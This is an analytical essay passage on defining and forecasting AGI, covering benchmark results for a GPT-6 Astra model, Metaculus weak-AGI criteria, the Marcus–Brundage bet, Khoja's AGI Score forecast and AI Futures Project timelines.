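Some of the evidence comes from tests of Astra itself. OpenAI reported 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems; 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work through typed commands; and 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools. The society also lists results from OSWorld 2.0, AutomationBench, Agents' Last Exam and ARC-AGI-3. Only ARC-AGI-3 has a baseline from the general public. Hardly any adult could solve even one of the FrontierMath problems, so a score of 97.6% shows that Astra is extraordinary at mathematics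 but not whether it has an adult's breadth of ability.

The society had only evidence from earlier GPT models for two of the oldest proposals, Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test. Astra is far more capable than GPT-4.5, but it wouldn't necessarily do better at passing for human in the imitation game, since a developer may train a newer model to be useful and candid even if that makes it worse at playing a part. A system passes the Lovelace Test by originating something that its designers can't explain by its design.

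The Lovelace Test is close to what Vannacci demands, and it has the same fault. If "it predicts tokens" counts as an explanation of a model's output, no language model can ever pass, but if the designers have to explain in detail how the system arrived at a particular result, almost anything a large model produces will pass, including its mistakes.

According to OpenAI, a stronger internal model produced the proposed Navier–Stokes proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. The AGI Society treats the proof as relevant to what OpenAI can build, but warns against crediting one system with the work of several. Similarly, we don't call someone a great mathematician for checking a colleague's proof. The warning would be somewhat weaker if OpenAI sold the two models as a single product that passed work from one to the other, because the product would then be the thing to test.

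Astra was not directly evaluated on other proposed dimensions. The older proposals cover much that no benchmark score measures. Nilsson's employment test requires a system to do the jobs that people do for pay, and the Robot Student Test requires it to earn a degree by taking classes alongside human students. The Marcus–Brundage test requires it to complete eight of ten difficult tasks. In the Coffee Test, named after the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine has to walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Astra couldn't attempt this without a robot, and Stephen Hawking couldn't have done it either after he became paralyzed.

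## Forecasts that rest on an adult-level threshold

Nobody can prove a prediction of "AGI by 2030" wrong unless it comes with a test. If the best system of 2030 does most office work but can't learn a trade, some readers will say the forecast came true and others will say it failed. The play-money betting market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* had this problem. A "yes" bet would pay out only if industry experts agreed that weak AGI had arrived, and one user refused to bet on those terms because they considered such experts biased.

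Forecasters usually replace the idea of general intelligence with a list of tests, which is easier to check. But a system may pass every test without being general, and a very capable system may fail to pass one of them.

### A question held open by an Atari game

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has asked about 1,800 people when the first "weakly general" AI system will appear. The question's author, Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, built it from older tests. Our World in Data (2023) reprints the rules, under which a single system must do four things:

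1. Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for a program that judges can't tell from a person in typed conversation.
2. Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can work out what a pronoun refers to.
3. Reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
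4. Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen alone and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

The rules describe all of this as easy for a typical college-educated person, although three-quarters of SAT takers score below the level the third test requires. The system must also be "unified", able, for example, to explain its answer to an SAT problem or report its progress in the game. Either a demonstration or a credible statement by the developers settles the question. If people dispute the result, the author and two experts he chooses vote on it.

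*The Threshold of Weak AGI* (Smith, 2026), an AI-generated article, reports that Ethan Mollick judged in March that models had met every criterion except the Atari game. A strict judge could still object to two of the others. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) called the Turing test the hardest of the four criteria because it is the only one in which an opponent tries to expose the machine. GPT-4.5 passed for human in conversations of about five minutes, but expert judges with more time might have caught it. Few people doubt that the leading models can do the mathematics on the SAT, but the limit on how many SAT exams a model may see in training is hard to verify because outsiders can't count them.

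*Montezuma's Revenge* made sense as a test in 2020 because the player must collect keys and avoid traps for a long time before scoring much, so a program that learns by trial and error gets very little feedback. Models that can work out ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games might well manage it now, although those games don't require quick timing and *Montezuma's Revenge* does. But somebody has to run the trial under the stated conditions, and an AI company has little to gain from testing its models on a game released in 1984.

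When the play-money market opened, Metaculus's forecast for weakly general AI was 18 October 2025. By that October, the forecast date had moved two years later. The site's forecasts for a stricter "general AI" question have changed differently since then.

| Metaculus question | Median, October 2025 | Median, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First weakly general AI | 17 October 2027 | 3 September 2027 |
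| First general AI | June 2033 | 8 November 2030 |
| Months from weak AGI to superintelligence | 32.8 | 28.1 |

The date for the harder question came forward by more than two and a half years, while the date for the easier one moved by six weeks. A plausible reason is that people forecasting the easier question are now mostly guessing when someone will run the remaining test. This also affects the question in the last row, which measures the time from weak AGI to superintelligence. If nobody reports a successful run of the Atari game until 2029, that gap will shrink without superintelligence coming any sooner.

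A developer could also meet the criteria without building anything general. *None of these indicators actually imply that the "AGI" meeting them would be dangerous* describes how someone might further train a model such as GPT-5 on SAT questions, pronoun puzzles and the Atari game. The system would be unified because one set of weights would handle all three, but the extra training would probably make it worse at dissimilar tasks. The forecasting question would then resolve even though employers would have no new reason to buy the system.

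### A score of 95% by the end of 2028

In October 2025, Adam Khoja, a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, gave a 50% chance that a company would publicly release a model with an AGI Score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. The first forecast implies a chance of roughly 20% a year. If 2028 ends without such a model, his forecasts imply a 60% chance over the next two years (0.3/0.5), or about 37% a year. This increase makes sense if routine work closes most of the gaps early and only one discovery remains to be made.

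Khoja and Hiscott sort advances in AI into three kinds. "Business-as-usual" work is incremental research and engineering. A "standard breakthrough" is about as big as the step that produced OpenAI's first reasoning models in 2024. A "paradigm shift" reshapes the field, like the arrival of pretrained Transformers, the networks behind today's language models. They think business-as-usual work will be enough for vision, hearing, speed, working memory and hallucination, but that long-term memory storage needs a standard breakthrough. They think nothing on their list needs a paradigm shift.

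Their optimism about memory rests partly on the attention the problem was getting. The heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all recently discussed it, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei thought ideas close to existing ones could solve it. These men have products to sell, but their companies also decide where much of the research money goes. The OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy, however, had just estimated that AGI was about a decade away.

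Later developments only partly match Khoja's sorting. Hallucination and speed have improved greatly, as he expected. He also classed an intuitive grasp of physics as routine, reasoning that general progress improves many abilities at once, but he acknowledged that researchers such as Yann LeCun think it may need something more fundamental. So far the evidence favors LeCun's view, since GPT-5.5 did no better than guessing on a 2026 test of whether objects will touch.

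To reach the 95% threshold, a model with full marks elsewhere would still need at least five of the ten points for memory storage. Memory could therefore keep this forecast unresolved, much as the Atari game does with Metaculus's question. The memory requirement is far better justified, though, because lasting memory matters in almost any job.

However, a model could pass the 95-point threshold without an important ability. Avoiding hallucination is worth four points, so a model that earned none of them and full marks for everything else would score 96. Khoja's forecast would then come true with a system that no law firm could leave unsupervised. The forecast also has no designated judge, so graders who disagreed could put the same model on either side of 95.

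Khoja later added a note to the Substack copy of his essay with Hiscott. He wrote that the latest models had made him more confident in the forecast, which he now stated as a score of at least 95. Presumably he meant that the gaps were closing about as fast as he had expected, so he expected to revise his 50% estimate less. He can't have meant that the event had become more likely, because he left both probabilities unchanged.

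### Eight tasks out of ten

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* describes a bet made on 30 December 2024 between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice if AI can do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027; otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Both consider eight successes strong evidence that AI has become general.

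At those stakes, the bet favors Brundage only if his chance of winning is above about 91%. An early sample of 54 forecasters in Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance. But the odds may not fully reflect what the two men believe, since both promised to donate their stakes whoever wins.

The bet's terms describe four tasks as within reach of ordinary adults, two as expert work and four as the limit of what the most proficient people can do. The table relies on the assumption that the tasks are listed in that order. The last column is an estimate based on evidence available in late 2026, since a panel of judges will decide the bet.

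| Task | Human level | Likely status |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions | Ordinary adult | Uncertain, because video remains difficult |
| Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Ordinary adult | Probably met |
| Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious hallucinations | Ordinary adult | Plausible |
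| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it | Ordinary adult | Partly met |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Expert | Plausible |
| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Expert | Close, but "bug-free" is hard to establish |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | Elite | No good evidence |
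| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Elite | No good evidence |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre discoveries | Elite | Arguable |
| Convert written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check | Elite | Probably close |

An amendment made the task both clearer and harder by requiring obituaries of the length and quality found in the *New York Times*, which few ordinary adults could write.

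Whether a model has passed the video game task can depend heavily on how the task is worded. Kenny (2026), in *An LLM Beat NetHack*, reports that GPT-6 Astra won the notoriously difficult dungeon game in September, on its third attempt and after 37,140 turns. Astra wrote its own harness but could also consult the game's source code, so it was hardly learning from play. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* reports that Astra also finished that puzzle game, at a cost of $571, but people have been explaining the game online for years.

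In Minecraft, GPT-6 Astra got further than any other AI in a 141-hour test. But according to Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*, it went back to farming potatoes after a monster blew it up. Simon Chen (2026) found in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* that leading models win that card game more than 90% of the time at the easiest setting and at most 20% at the hardest. A judge who stressed "the basics" would probably pass a model with this record, while one who stressed "almost any" and "original puzzles" might not.

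Even if AI succeeded at all six ordinary and expert tasks, Brundage would still need two more successes. Converting proofs looks like the easiest of the elite tasks, since Astra formalised the Navier–Stokes proof, although the requirement suggested in an amendment is 20 successes on 20 papers from different areas. For the eighth success, he may need the judges to accept that proof, or something like it, as a paradigm-shifting scientific discovery, and that ruling could easily decide the bet.

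AI could also reach eight tasks by completing the six harder ones and only two of the ordinary ones, which would leave it unable to follow a film or learn a new game. But an educated adult would fail most of the tasks, and Forrester complains that several look more like superintelligence than AGI. Failing the bet would therefore be weak evidence about whether AI had reached adult level, even if Marcus and Brundage are right that success would be strong evidence. *2025 in AI predictions* records a narrower forecast from Marcus, that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. The bet allows several systems, with some tailoring to each task.

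The terms avoid the Atari problem because judges may count a task as feasible even if nobody has attempted it, provided it would take only modest resources, say $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. But that gives the judges wide discretion, and the trader who distrusted industry experts might object to the judges too.

### Forecasts of what AI can do in practice

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, defines its milestones by what AI would be worth to a company. An automated coder is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher is one so useful that a company would rather rely on AI alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. Top-expert-dominating AI is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks.

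These definitions build in an effect on the world, but they are harder to check than an exam. No company will actually face a choice between firing its engineers and giving up AI, so observers have to guess what it would choose. The group used to estimate the date of the automated coder from METR's time horizons, without knowing what horizon would be long enough. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, preferred to use coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Their simplest model assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate:

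months to go = *d* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1))

Here *u* is today's uplift, *U* is the uplift that corresponds to an automated coder, and *d* is the doubling time in months. Daniel Kokotajlo estimated *u* = 2, *U* = 20 and *d* = 5. These values require log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings, which take 21 months and give a date of May 2028.

The starting figure is very uncertain. A METR study measured an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought too low, while Anthropic's staff estimated their own at about 4. Using 1.2 in the formula moves the date to spring 2029, and using 4 moves it to autumn 2027. The forecasters also considered other methods, and their overall estimates differed widely.

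| Forecaster, August 2026 | Median date for the automated coder | 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | November 2027 | January 2027 to April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2029 | January 2027 to January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | January 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved Kokotajlo's date from late 2029 to mid-2028.

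In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts this to a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo had put the chance of that at less than 4%. The whole group now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and its members put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Much of this depends on a rough estimate, as METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times.

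Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects to the last step. METR's evidence concerns the automation of AI research, and an AI that excels at such research may still need data from other fields before it can beat experts in them. He also thinks more computing power for experiments probably explains some of the acceleration. His first point is strong, because the report on Anthropic contains no evidence about how easily skill at AI research transfers to law or medicine.

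Numerical predictions at least let forecasters check how far off they were. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. By November, they thought AI's contribution to the speed of research was five months ahead of the scenario.

Narrower practical forecasts are even easier to grade. *AI and Its Consequences*, a post on Khoja's Substack, gave a 90% chance that by the end of March 2027 agents would succeed half the time at software tasks that take people eight hours or more. Claude Opus 4.6 passed that mark in February 2026, according to METR's central estimate of 12 hours. But practical criteria can still be unclear. *hurtling through 2026* describes a prediction about a mathematics journal that AI at first seemed to have plainly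 met, but that looked more ambiguous on a second look.

### Why the dates can come in either order

A company could automate its programming before any system reached adult level in every area, because software engineers don't need to judge rhythms or play Atari games. An automated coder that worked only with text could not score above 72% on the AGI Score, so Khoja's forecast would remain unresolved even while the company ran largely on AI. The latest median forecasts suggest that a superhuman AI researcher may arrive in the same year as a "weakly general" system, or even before it. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) titles one part of his survey of the new forecasts "Time Until What?", a fair question to ask about any of them.

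AI could also reach the adult-level threshold before it can replace many workers. None of the 47 components of the AGI Score is programming, and most educated adults can't program, so a model could score 95% and be of no use to a software company. It might also cost more than the people it would replace, or make mistakes that take an hour to find. On Metaculus, 28 forecasters expect only 39.7% of Americans to have jobs five years after AGI, compared with about 60% now. A fall that steep would require AI that employers could afford and trust, but none of the four tests for weakly general AI measures cost or reliability.

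The two kinds of date also affect each other. If automated researchers discovered how to give models a lasting memory, Khoja's 95% could follow the automated coder within months. If humans discovered this instead, the automated coder could arrive sooner, because an agent that remembered a company's code from week to week would be a better engineer.
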